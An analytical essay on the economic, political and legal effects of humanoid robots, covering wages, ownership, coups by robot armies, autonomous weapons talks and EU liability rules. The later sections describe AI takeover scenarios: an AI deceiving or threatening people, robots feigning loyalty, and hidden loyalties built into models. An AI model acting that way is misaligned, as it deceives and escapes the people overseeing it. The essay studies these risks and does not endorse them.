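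Robots could also arrive much faster than industrial robots did. The United States took about 14 years to add one industrial robot per thousand workers. If the world made five million humanoids a year and a tenth of them went to the United States, the country would add about three humanoids per thousand workers every year.

About two-thirds of the cost of an industrial robot pays for local specialists who install, program and maintain it, according to Acemoglu and Restrepo. A robot that could follow ordinary instructions would need less of their help, and so would create fewer of these jobs. But very cheap robots would also save customers more money, which would raise demand for whatever work people still did.

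### If machines could do all the work

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest case, in which a machine can replace a person at anything:

output = AK + BL

If K machines each produce A and L workers each produce B, workers' share of income is BL ÷ (AK + BL). As the number of machines grows, total income rises and workers' share falls towards zero, but each worker still produces B, so wages stay at B.

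Wages would rise quickly if people and machines were close but imperfect substitutes. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoids to immigration. If newcomers have the same skills as existing workers, wages return to their original level once investment in buildings and tools catches up with the larger population. If their skills differ, existing workers can specialise in what they do relatively well, and their total earnings rise, although those competing most directly with the newcomers may earn less.

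But wages could also fall. Investors who used to buy tools for workers might buy robots instead, so each worker would have less equipment and produce less. If robots could do everything people do and kept multiplying while land and natural resources stayed fixed, each extra worker would also add less and less output. In the version of the model where technology improves only the machines, wages then fall towards zero.

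Wages might rise for years before they fell. While some tasks still need people, automating the others makes human work more valuable, because workers can move to the tasks that remain. Once machines can do those tasks too, human work loses that added value. High wages during the transition would therefore be weak evidence that wages will stay high afterward.

The table uses invented numbers for an economy that grows tenfold, with the same number of workers and constant prices.

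| | Before | Wages double | Wages stagnate | Wages halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Paid to workers | 60 | 120 | 60 | 30 |
| Paid to owners | 40 | 880 | 940 | 970 |
| Labour share | 60 per cent | 12 per cent | 6 per cent | 3 per cent |

If wages double, workers can buy twice as much, but their share of total income falls from 60 per cent to 12 per cent. They might still struggle to buy a house by the sea, because robots can't make more coastline and the robots' owners would have 22 times their previous income to bid with. The owners would do about equally well in any of the three outcomes.

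Trammell and Korinek are much more confident that labour's share of income will fall than about what will happen to wages. They find an exception, where machines can reproduce themselves but people remain important in making consumer goods, but they set it aside because it depends on a very particular balance between the two. Some people might keep their jobs because customers want a human, for example in childcare, sport or religious services.

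### Why ownership might concentrate

A worker with enough shares in robot companies could do well even if wages fell. But buying a robot might not bring much profit if a few firms control the model it runs on and every update, as Liu warns could happen.

Competition between suppliers determines who gets the savings from robots. If a robot saves a bakery $50,000 a year and only one company sells a model that can bake, that company can charge nearly $50,000 a year for it. If five companies sell one, they will undercut each other until the price is close to their costs. The bakery then keeps the savings, or passes them on as cheaper bread when other bakeries have robots too.

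Data could help a leading company stay ahead. Its robots record their successes and failures as they work, and those records improve the model. A better model attracts more customers, whose robots collect more data. Training the model also requires expensive chips, and customers who change suppliers might have to retrain staff and replace equipment. Liu cites an OECD study that found high concentration, barriers to entry and switching costs in the infrastructure that AI relies on. He presents concentration among robot suppliers as a tendency, since few businesses use such robots yet.

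Having to rent robots, which worries Perlo and colleagues, becomes a problem when only one supplier offers them. Renting isn't bad in itself, as most airline passengers manage well without owning a plane.

Several things work against concentration. Hardware is getting cheaper, and people have used a leading language model to control a $150 robot arm. Perlo and colleagues note that Physical Intelligence and Unitree have released resources that anyone can build on. Some models can already run many kinds of robot, which makes it easier to change manufacturers. Leads can also be short. This autumn, general language models overtook specialised robot models in some rankings within weeks.

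Many companies make robot hardware, but two, AgiBot and Unitree, shipped between 54 and 76 per cent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, depending on the count. Free AI models wouldn't necessarily end concentration either, because if everyone had a good model, profits would go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as precision gears, chips or land with a power connection.

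Countries could also diverge. *Automation and Growth Patterns in an Open Economy* (Momoda, Ogawa and Shimizu, 2024) models two countries between which robots move freely. Whenever one country keeps growing through full automation, the other stops growing, because robots go where they have the greatest advantage over workers. Even a slight difference in robots' productivity between the countries is enough to cause this. In practice, shortages of land and power would push some robots elsewhere, so the outcome would probably be less extreme. People in a country without robots could still receive income from them by owning shares in the leading country, provided that country's government let them collect the profits.

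### Taxes, public shares and adjustment funds

| Remedy | How it would work | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Robot tax | Owners pay for each robot, or for the work it does | It discourages useful machines, and "robot" is hard to define |
| Public ownership stake | A public fund holds shares in robot companies and pays everyone a dividend | The state must buy or take the shares, and then profits from companies it regulates |
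| Automatic adjustment fund | Employers or robot users pay into a fund that supports affected workers and regions | Retraining helps only if there are jobs to train for |

The strongest argument for a robot tax applies to machines that are only slightly cheaper than the workers they would replace. A tax of $5 an hour would raise the costs of the two robots that do a $30-an-hour job from $27 and $6 an hour to $32 and $11. The employer would keep the worker instead of using the more expensive robot, and the economy would lose only $3 an hour in savings. If the cheaper robot were available, the employer would still buy it and pay the tax.

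A government that taxed robots would struggle to decide whether a driverless excavator or a smart dishwasher counts as one. It could avoid this problem by taxing profits in general, but companies could move either their robots or their profits abroad. A tax is also unlikely to preserve the role of human labour permanently. Trammell and Korinek think permanently steering technology in workers' favour would probably be very inefficient, and so very difficult.

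Public ownership would give people an income that didn't depend on having a job. Alaska already does something similar, paying residents a yearly dividend from a state investment fund built on oil money. In the invented economy where wages stagnate, a tenth of the owners' income would be 94, more than total wages of 60. But fast growth requires owners to reinvest much of their income. If they reinvested half, the dividend would be 47. The fund could sell shares to pay out more, but that would shrink its stake.

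A government that waited until robots were obviously profitable would have to pay a high price for shares in robot companies or take them by force. If it bought early, it might back the wrong companies, though a diversified fund would reduce that risk. Citizens would also depend on the state to keep paying them, even if it no longer needed their work.

Adjustment funds suit a period when robots displace some workers but other jobs remain. Liu proposes that the funds pay for retraining, local support and wage insurance, which replaces part of the lost pay when someone has to take a worse-paid job. Support would start automatically when indicators such as local wages or hours worsened, so workers wouldn't have to wait for a new law. He accepts that the charges could discourage the adoption of useful robots if governments set them too high.

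The German evidence supports wage insurance, because the workers who had to leave their employers suffered most while average earnings hardly changed. Wage insurance would go to those workers, whereas an equal dividend would divide the same money among everyone. If machines eventually did all the work, there would be no new wage to top up, and the income would have to come from a public stake or a broad tax on capital instead.

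## How could control of robots become political power?

Robots could give a government more power over its own citizens, because it would no longer need them as workers and soldiers. They could give one country power over others, because it could build far more weapons. And they could give AI systems power over people, because the systems could act without human help. All three would require much more capable machines than today's, since even the armed drones and ground vehicles in Ukraine still depend on human crews. But seizing a capital might take only a few thousand reliable robots, so it could become possible long before robots transform the economy.

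### What governments need people for

Even rulers who can't be voted out need other people's cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, trace much of the good that states do to this dependence. A state needs people to work, pay taxes, and serve as soldiers and police. The need for skilled workers and willing soldiers gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. Kulveit and colleagues think this pressure may matter even more than elections.

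Robots would weaken workers' power to put pressure on a government by striking. In the hypothetical economy that grew tenfold while wages stagnated, workers' share of income fell from 60 per cent to 6. With a flat income tax, their share of tax revenue would fall equally. A general strike that would once have cost the government at least 60 per cent of its revenue would now cost it 6 per cent.

Binder compares people to horses, which worked in fields and carried cavalry until engines replaced them. The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because people would enter the transition with votes, property and lawyers, and could use them to protect their position while the state still needed their work.

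Paying everyone a dividend would prevent poverty, but citizens would then depend on a government that, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, no longer needed their taxes. Shares that people owned outright would leave them less exposed than a yearly payment that parliament could cancel.

### Oil states as a test

Binder warns that full automation could make every state like a petrostate, whose rulers live on oil money and can therefore ignore their people. Political scientists call such states "rentier states". Their citizens pay little tax, so they have less reason to demand a say in how the government spends money. Their rulers can also buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

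Research on oil supports part of this argument. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those relying on oil exports tended to be less democratic. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that oil-rich countries differ from others in many ways besides oil. They followed individual countries over long periods, some from the nineteenth century, and found that countries did not generally become more authoritarian as they came to rely on oil or minerals. Ross and Jørgen Andersen replied in 2014 that the effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took control of oil income from foreign companies.

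If Ross and Andersen are right, it matters a lot who collects the income from robots. A state that owned the robots would be more like a modern petrostate than a state that taxed thousands of private owners would be. Existing institutions matter too, since oil income seems more likely to keep autocrats in power than to bring down established democracies. Norway was a democracy when it found oil and still is one, and Venezuela held competitive elections for four decades while living largely on oil.

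But the rulers of oil states have always needed people to work as police officers, soldiers and clerks, even if they hired some of them abroad. Capable robots could do those jobs too, so the danger may be greater than it has been in oil states.

### When soldiers refuse

In March 1917, soldiers in Petrograd who were ordered to shoot at crowds mutinied and joined them, and the tsar abdicated within days. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but officers of the KGB's elite Alpha unit would not storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed on its third day.

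Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 Xu Qinxian, the general in charge of China's 38th Army, refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing. The leadership replaced and imprisoned him. Others were willing to take his place, so the army went in without him. But even the possibility of refusal can deter a ruler, who may never give an order he doubts his troops will obey.

Robots designed simply to obey would remove this check. Their makers could instead design them to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more reliably than a frightened conscript would. Either way, a few people would decide in advance what thousands of soldiers now decide for themselves, and a design mistake would affect every robot at once.

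### Coups that need few people

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that advanced AI could let a handful of people, or even one, seize power in an established democracy. Such countries rarely have military coups, because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer planning a coup with human soldiers has to persuade many people, any of whom could report him, but with robots he might not have to persuade anyone.

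The robots could be openly loyal to one person. Forethought describes a scenario in which an army rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival rises, and the head of state insists that they obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and his orders, but never make clear which comes first. Nobody has to be planning a coup at that point, but when the head of state later gives an illegal order, some of the robots obey it.

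The loyalty could also be secret. The head of an AI company might tell the AI systems that do its research to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. Eventually the army might buy robots that passed every test but were loyal to him. Researchers have already trained models to hide a goal until a chosen moment. Today this takes a lot of technical work and is easy to discover. Forethought expects hidden loyalties to become easier to build and harder to detect if AI takes over AI research, though detection methods would improve too.

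A company might also build a robot force in secret, or an attacker might hack into one that the state already had.

The number of accomplices depends on how many machines each person can control:

people needed = machines ÷ machines per operator

Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions. A battalion has several hundred soldiers, so suppose the plotters need 3,000 robots. They would have to recruit 3,000 operators if each robot needed its own, but only 30 if one person could direct a hundred. A coup takes days, so the plotters could abandon robots that broke, but they would need repair crews to stay in power for years.

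Coups by a few battalions worked because the rest of the army accepted the result or couldn't organise in time, so they are limited evidence that a similar number of robots could seize power. If 3,000 robots surrounded a parliament, human units might be quicker to resist them than to fight fellow soldiers. The plotters would probably need a much larger force or some claim to legitimacy, such as a disputed election.

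An elected leader can also take power step by step without robots. In an interview with AXRP (2025), a podcast on AI risk, Tom Davidson of Forethought calls Venezuela the best example. It had been a fairly healthy democracy for decades, but by 2020 most observers considered it authoritarian. Its leaders relied on human judges, officials and soldiers. AI could speed up this process by replacing officials who objected and helping to track opponents. Robots would matter most near the end, when the remaining opposition was protesting in the streets.

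Forethought says all this would require AI much more capable than today's. The AI would have to outperform top experts in fields such as strategy and cyberattack, and control robots that fully replace soldiers.

### Musk's "robot army"

According to Michigan Public (2025), Elon Musk told investors in October 2025 that he wouldn't feel comfortable building a "robot army" unless he had at least a strong influence over it. He added, "Not control, but strong influence." Two weeks later Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan that could give him up to 12 per cent of the company's stock. The plan's goals include selling a million robots, according to The Star's *Elon Musk's $1 trillion Tesla pay plan wins shareholder approval* (2025).

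Musk made the remark while arguing for a bigger stake in Tesla. He didn't propose using the robots as soldiers, but he assumed that whoever controls the company has influence over robots it has already sold. Michigan Public reports that he imagines a robot for every person on Earth, all running Tesla software. Tesla could change the behaviour of millions of them with an update, though an owner could switch off their own robot.

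Political power from controlling robots is hypothetical for now, because Tesla has not yet begun delivering its humanoids to customers. A government could take a company to court, seize its servers or arrest its managers, but those remedies would become less reliable if the police and the army used that company's robots.

### What armed robots do now

Drones have become central to the war in Ukraine. A person usually flies the drone by video and chooses the target. Some drones can follow a target on their own for the last few hundred metres, once the pilot has selected it. Activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in a few conflicts but are not yet widespread, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

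Jamming gives armies a strong reason to let drones pick their own targets. A drone that needs a pilot is useless once the enemy blocks its radio signal, unless it trails a fibre-optic cable, while one that picks its own targets can attack without a signal. But removing the pilot also removes the person who could refuse to attack.

Ground vehicles are less advanced. Ukrainian units use them mainly to carry supplies, lay mines and evacuate the wounded, which spares soldiers some of the most dangerous journeys at the front. Some carry machine guns. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade reported carrying out an attack near Kharkiv using only drones and ground vehicles, and in July 2025 another said Russian soldiers had surrendered to its machines. People controlled the machines remotely in both cases. Mud, rubble and lost signals often stop ground vehicles, and armies still need infantry to search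 buildings and hold ground.

Humanoid robots have hardly any military role. The American company Foundation is developing one, Phantom, for both military and industrial use. But a humanoid that falls over and struggles with stairs has few advantages over a tracked vehicle or a drone, and it costs far more than a small drone.

An all-robot army is a long way off, because it would need machines that can repair equipment, load ammunition and deal with civilians as well as fight. But drones may soon replace much of an army's firepower, and that could be enough to terrorise a population.

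A robot police force is even further away. An officer may have to climb stairs, calm a drunk or handcuff a struggling person without injuring them. This requires the kind of control over physical force that is hardest to achieve in robots, and a mistake could kill someone. Robots could take over surveillance and patrols much sooner. Cameras and drones can already follow a crowd, so a government might need fewer officers, though it would still need people to make arrests.

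If robots could ever do all the work of police officers, building enough of them would not take long. The United States has about 800,000 state and local police officers. If each officer works 1,800 hours a year and a robot could work 8,000, about 180,000 robots could cover the same hours. Denain and Rivière's lower estimate of production in 2030, after a sudden rise in demand, is 1.5 million humanoids a year. At that rate, building 180,000 would take about six weeks.

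### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty deals specifically with weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Countries have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 of them have ratified. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four others proposed starting formal negotiations at a conference in Geneva in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted a binding agreement that year.

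The conference decides by consensus, so any country can block a decision. The talks ran past their Friday deadline, and Russia was among the countries holding them up, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Early on Saturday, the countries agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028. The rules they propose could be binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

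The UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement. Activists accused Russia and the United States of weakening it, and pointed out that most countries supported work towards a treaty. The technology can spread a lot in two years. Small drones played a minor part in the war in Ukraine in 2022 but were widespread by 2024.

Even a strong agreement would do little about coups. The convention covers armed conflicts, including civil wars, but excludes riots and other internal disturbances. It therefore might not apply to a government that used armed robots against protesters.

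### What a two-year lead is worth

A country that automated its industry first could also gain power over other countries. Binder argues that a state with few people but plenty of robots could field more firepower than a much more populous rival, and that a two-year head start means four times the production if output doubles every year. More generally,

advantage = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

The table applies this to two countries that start at the same size, using growth rates discussed earlier.

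| Situation | Doubling time | Advantage from a two-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| Binder's headline estimate | 1 year | 4 times |
| Solar power and building delays, everything reinvested | 1.8 years | 2.2 times |
| The same, half reinvested | 3.6 years | 1.5 times |
| The same, a fifth reinvested | 9 years | 1.2 times |
| The American economy's long-run growth | 35 years | 1.04 times |

The advantage is also smaller during the transition from today's economy. In Binder's model, if machines run as much as they do now, energy output takes 6.2 years to quadruple. By then, a rival two years behind would have roughly doubled its output, so the leader would produce about twice as much energy.

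If both countries then grew at the same rate, the ratio between them would stay the same while the gap widened. If the leader had four factories and its rival had one, three more doublings would give them 32 and eight. Starting size matters just as much, because a country with half its rival's industry would need one full doubling to draw level.

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so it would have to triple its output to match all other countries, assuming their economies didn't grow. That would take about 19 months if US output doubled every year, but more than five years in Binder's transition. Other economies would probably grow over those five years.

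They also discuss the idea that having twice a rival's GDP could mean 30 years of technological advantage. The American economy normally takes about 30 years to double, so the figure makes sense if the extra output comes from better technology. In Binder's calculation, though, the country simply builds more of the same machines, which makes the figure less plausible. For example, the American economy is about thirty times the size of Switzerland's, but Swiss engineering isn't a century behind. A large automated economy could still put more robots to work on research, so greater output might lead to better technology later.

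### Why the leader might not win

Rivals could shorten a country's lead in robots by copying its technology, but copying would not end that lead. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States, partly thanks to spies. Stealing an AI model or the plans for a robot could likewise save a country years of research, but the country would still need precision gears, machine tools and power stations to build robots in large numbers.

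The American nuclear monopoly is also a useful precedent for how a country with a large lead behaves. For four years the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons and had by far the largest economy, but it didn't use these advantages to take over the world. It had few bombs at first, its public was tired of war, and many of its leaders had no wish to conquer anyone. Another government with a similar advantage might act differently.

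Trade limits the power of a country that leads in robotics but can't make everything itself. China still depends heavily on imports for the sensors that measure force in a robot's joints and has limited access to advanced chips, while other countries rely on Chinese robots and parts. Suppliers could hold back a country that seemed likely to dominate them. The leading country could respond by stockpiling parts or making its own, but the time this took would shrink its lead.

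Rivals could also form an alliance. A country four times as strong as each of its rivals would only match four of them combined. Such alliances are hard to hold together, because the stronger country can offer one member cheap robots in return for leaving.

Nuclear weapons make conquest extremely risky, even for a country with far more industry. A country needs only a few surviving missiles to destroy its attacker's largest cities, so having ten times as many drones doesn't make an invasion safe. An automated economy might eventually be able to stop nearly every missile, or find every submarine that carries them. Until then, the country leading in robotics would get more from economic pressure than from war, and would have the most power over countries with neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed ally.

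Deterrence is less useful against sabotage. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases thousands of kilometres from the front, using small drones it had smuggled into Russia on lorries. A robot economy would have many exposed targets, such as transformers and chip factories. A country that expected to fall hopelessly behind might attack them while it still could. A race for industrial dominance could therefore lead to war even if nobody achieved it.

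### China's bet on embodied AI

China has gone furthest in making robots part of its national strategy. *Embodied AI: China's Big Bet on Smart Robots* (Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, reports that the government named embodied AI as a priority in its March 2025 work report. The Communist Party's Central Committee later recommended it as a new source of growth for the next five-year plan. China hopes that robots will revive its slowing economy and make up for a shortage of workers as its population ages. Exporting robots could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology. Some Chinese researchers also think that learning from the physical world is the best route to AGI.

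China's military is interested too. Its newspaper, *PLA Daily*, has described future machines that observe the battlefield and make tactical decisions themselves, so jamming would affect them much less. It expects them to command as well as fight. This ambition doesn't show that the military has such machines.

China's central government leaves much of the work to provinces and cities, and plans to expand whatever succeeds. The city of Beijing concentrates on chips, Shanghai on components, Guangdong and Zhejiang on humanoids, and Hubei on smart vehicles. Beijing has a fund of 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, to spend on AI and robotics over fifteen years. Shanghai's fund for embodied AI started with 560 million yuan, less than 1 per cent as much.

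Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer warn that provinces may duplicate each other's work, as they did with electric cars. That industry wasted a great deal of money and built too many factories, but it became the world leader. In November 2025 China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country had more than 150 humanoid makers and warned that a flood of near-identical robots could crowd out research. Many local governments are also deep in debt. If robots don't become useful before the money runs out, China could be left with a lot of unwanted humanoids.

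Zvenyhorodskyi and Singer find that most American interest in embodied AI comes from companies. The US government has focused more on imports, and in September 2025 the Commerce Department began investigating whether foreign robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. In April 2025, South Korea brought its companies and universities together in a humanoid alliance. Tariffs could protect American robot makers from Chinese competition, but they would make robots and parts more expensive for American factories.

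### Would authoritarian states have an advantage?

Davidson and MacAskill consider whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance. They might, partly because an authoritarian government can hold down consumption to reinvest more, and can build power stations and mines over local objections.

Suppose a democracy starts two years early but reinvests only a fifth of its output, which doubles its economy every 5.9 years in the calculation based on Binder's combined estimate. An authoritarian state of the same size reinvests half and doubles every 2.3 years. The late starter catches up when

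t ÷ 5.9 = (t − 2) ÷ 2.3

where t is the number of years since the democracy began. The answer is about 3.3 years, so the authoritarian state needs only 15 months to make up a two-year lead.

The Soviet Union tried something similar. It invested heavily and grew fast for several decades, then slowed down, partly because it ran out of spare workers to operate the new machines. Robots would remove that limit. Officials choosing what to build would still waste resources, though good AI planning might reduce the waste.

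Democracies can also save a lot when they feel threatened. During the Second World War the United States devoted roughly two-fifths of its output to the war. Autocrats also have to worry that whoever controls a robot army could overthrow them. Dictators often split their armed forces into rival units to prevent coups, but doing the same with robots would make them less efficient. Authoritarian states therefore probably have an advantage in building quickly, but a smaller one than the arithmetic suggests.

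### If AI systems took power themselves

Some researchers worry that AI systems with goals of their own could take control from people altogether. Robots matter to this argument because an AI that wiped out humanity today would soon shut down, with no one to provide the electricity, cooling and replacement parts its chips need.

Forethought observes that many routes to an AI takeover involve controlling new physical infrastructure, so faster industrial growth could make a takeover possible sooner. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* describes how, without robots, extra intelligence would eventually run out of useful economic work, perhaps once everyone has the equivalent of a hundred PhDs checking each small decision.

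An AI might not need robots to gain power, because it could act through people. It could pay, deceive or threaten them, and it could take over machines that are already connected to the internet. Human rulers also depend on other people for nearly everything, including running power stations. Workers who didn't know they were helping an AI would have no reason to stop.

This objection is convincing about gaining power but less so about keeping it. An AI that relied on millions of people could lose their cooperation, as the tsar did in 1917, once they found out they were working for it. To be safe from a strike, it would need robots that could run mines, power stations and chip factories without human help. Today's robots are far from able to do this, and even the best language models can barely control a robot well enough to load a dishwasher. A useful warning sign would be how much of this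 work robots could keep going if every human worker stayed at home.

A human coup could also put an AI in charge by accident. Forethought considers a leader who seizes power with robots that only pretend to share his aims. He might hold power for a while before the robots removed him too.

Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower process in which people could lose most of their influence without anyone deciding to take it away. Governments would hand work to AI because it was cheaper, because their rivals were doing it, and because AI officials wouldn't take bribes or build up power of their own. Elections would continue, but politicians would rely on AI to write and explain the laws. 80,000 Hours notes that people who expect very fast progress tend to worry about a sudden loss of control, while those who expect slower progress worry more about this kind of decline.

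Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that such accounts describe how each loss of influence leads to the next, but leave out how people who notice the losses might resist by organising, changing the law or refusing to use the technology. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's comparison of a new technology to an open door, which people can choose whether to go through. Jedlička also expects that fear of advanced AI could cause serious conflict before the technology arrives.

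He is right that people rarely accept such changes quietly. But their resistance works partly because others need their labour, so it matters when they resist. A strike by lorry drivers can bring a country to a halt within days, but it would cause little disruption once most lorries drive themselves.

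## What would the law have to cover?

European law will soon require makers to assess the risks of robots that learn, and will let injured people claim compensation for faulty software. American law relies more on lawsuits after an accident. Both mainly cover individual products. Almost no laws require companies to report how robots change people's work, or limit how many robots one person may command.

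### Safety before sale

The European Union has the most detailed safety rules. Its *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, applies from 20 January 2027. Makers must assess a machine's risks, remove them where possible and protect people from the rest. A machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must stay within its "defined task and movement space", communicate its planned actions to its operators and allow correction at any time.

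Those requirements suit a factory robot better than a general-purpose one, whose appeal is that its owner can give it jobs the maker never listed. A maker could define the task as "housework", but would then have to assess everything from carrying a kettle to lifting a toddler. The maker could instead restrict the robot to tested chores, which would make it safer but much less useful.

Two-legged robots also fit the regulation poorly. It requires machines to be stable enough not to fall over, and normally requires a stopped machine to cut the power to its actuators, which would topple a walking robot. It allows a monitored stop with the power on where the machine's operation requires one. If current technology can't fully meet a requirement, the maker must get as close as possible. The regulation therefore doesn't ban walking robots, but whether one complies is largely a matter of judgement.

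Makers can assess most machines themselves, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists six categories that need an outside assessor. These include machines in which a self-evolving, machine-learning system ensures safety, such as by detecting people and stopping the arm. A network that only folds shirts doesn't need this check if a conventional system limits the arm's speed and force. That exemption is reasonable for folding shirts, but a robot that cooks could still tip a pan of boiling water even at limited speed and force.

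The regulation leaves out weapons, machines designed for the military or police, and household appliances that fall under EU rules for electrical or radio equipment. It is not obvious whether a humanoid robot that does laundry counts as a household appliance, and regulators should settle the question before many homes have one.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, would also have placed direct duties on makers of high-risk AI in machinery. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed those duties to avoid overlap. The European Commission must now add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, including monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. These requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, so robots could be sold under the new machinery rules for 18 months before the AI requirements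 take effect. The AI Act's high-risk duties start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as evaluating workers, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in other regulated products. A warehouse robot that also evaluated workers could come under the December 2027 duties.

Technical standards set out the law's requirements in more detail. They are voluntary, but EU law presumes that a machine meets the legal requirements if it follows an officially recognised standard. For robots that work beside people, the standards limit how hard a robot may press on each part of the body, for example about 140 newtons on a hand and 65 on the face. A robot arm can stay within these limits by measuring and reducing its own force, but a humanoid can't do this when it falls.

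In February 2026 a Chinese government committee released a national standard system for humanoid robots and embodied AI. According to Liu, it sets priorities in six areas but doesn't require regular reports on where robots work or how they affect jobs.

| Rule or standard | Covers | Status | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Most machines, including many robots | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Weapons, military and police machines, some appliances |
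| EU requirements for high-risk AI in machinery | AI that affects safety | Due by 2 August 2028 | AI that is not high-risk |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots, including those near people | Revised in 2025, voluntary | Homes |
| ISO 13482 | Service robots | Voluntary | Industrial robots |
| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial robots that must actively balance | In preparation | Homes |
| China's 2026 standard system | Humanoids and embodied AI | National framework for standards | Regular reporting on use and jobs |

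The United States has no general approval process for robots before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can seek a recall, and companies must tell it about dangerous defects. The workplace safety agency has no standard specifically for robots and relies on employers' general duty to keep workers safe.

### Why one approval is not enough

An AI-driven robot may behave differently after every update, whereas a conventional factory arm keeps doing what it did when an engineer approved it. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the maker had not foreseen or planned it and it creates enough extra risk to require certain new safety measures. A planned monthly update therefore usually wouldn't count, even if it changed how the robot moved. The maker must consider the robot's intended evolution in the original risk assessment, but it can't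 assess changes it doesn't foresee.

Testing every update thoroughly would take a long time. If serious injuries happen at a rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below one per million hours, a tester needs

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T ≈ 3 ÷ λ = 3 million hours

without a serious injury. A thousand robots running nonstop would need about four months. If the maker sent out an update every month, each version would be out of date before its test ended. A fleet of 100,000 robots in customers' homes would finish in 30 hours, but then the customers' families would be the test subjects.

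A regulator could instead require makers to release each update in stages, first in simulation, then on a few robots behind barriers, and only then in homes. It would also need dependable benchmarks, but Perlo and colleagues find that few exist for embodied AI. They want tests of how well training in simulation carries over to the real world, and of whether someone can trick a robot into ignoring its safety rules. They also doubt that laboratories accustomed to testing materials and locks could judge embodied AI.

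### Who pays when a home robot injures a visitor?

Suppose a family in the EU buys a home robot in 2027. One night the maker installs an update that lets it carry things faster. The next evening the robot turns while carrying a dish and knocks over a visitor, who breaks her wrist. The robot runs on another company's AI model, and a remote operator was supervising it at the time.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, treats software as a product. The visitor would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

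The maker is the obvious company to sue. Makers can normally escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after they sold the product, but not if it came from an update under their control or from the lack of an update needed for safety. If the maker is outside the EU, the visitor can also claim from the importer.

If the AI model caused the defect, its supplier is liable too, and the visitor can claim the full amount from either company. But if the family had replaced the model with a free one from the internet, the visitor might have only a negligence claim against her hosts. The directive excludes open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, and a family that modifies its own robot for use at home doesn't become its manufacturer.

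The directive doesn't make owners liable. A court would decide under national law whether the family was negligent, for example by ignoring an instruction to keep guests away from the robot. Even if the family was negligent, the maker would owe the visitor full compensation, because a third party's fault doesn't reduce the maker's liability. The visitor's own fault could reduce that liability, for example if she had pushed the robot as a joke.

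The hardest case is a robot steered by a remote operator. The directive covers a digital service if the robot can't perform one of its functions without that service, so a dangerous delay in the video link could count as a defect. If the link worked and the operator steered the robot into the visitor, there may have been no defect. The visitor would then have to prove negligence under national law, and if she did, the operator's employer would normally pay.

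The visitor would also need evidence. If her claim is plausible, the court can order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, and it presumes a defect if they don't. It can also presume a defect after an obvious malfunction, or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and a defect seems likely. The companies can try to rebut these presumptions. She has three years to sue, but the Machinery Regulation requires machines to keep records of their safety decisions for only one year, so the best evidence may be gone if she waits.

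The maker might argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Makers could be tempted to use this defence when a neural network does something its developers can't explain. EU countries can abolish the defence for particular kinds of product, and home robots would be a good candidate.

Countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and many are late. LexBlog's tally *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*, first published in 2025, lists only Croatia, Hungary and Lithuania as having adopted their laws by August 2026. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* reports no known public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. Five days before the deadline, Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).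 Where a country is late, the visitor generally can't use the directive against a private company, though she might be able to sue the state for her loss.

The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. But Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that a substantial modification or update could bring an older product under the new rules, so a robot sold in 2025 might come under them later.

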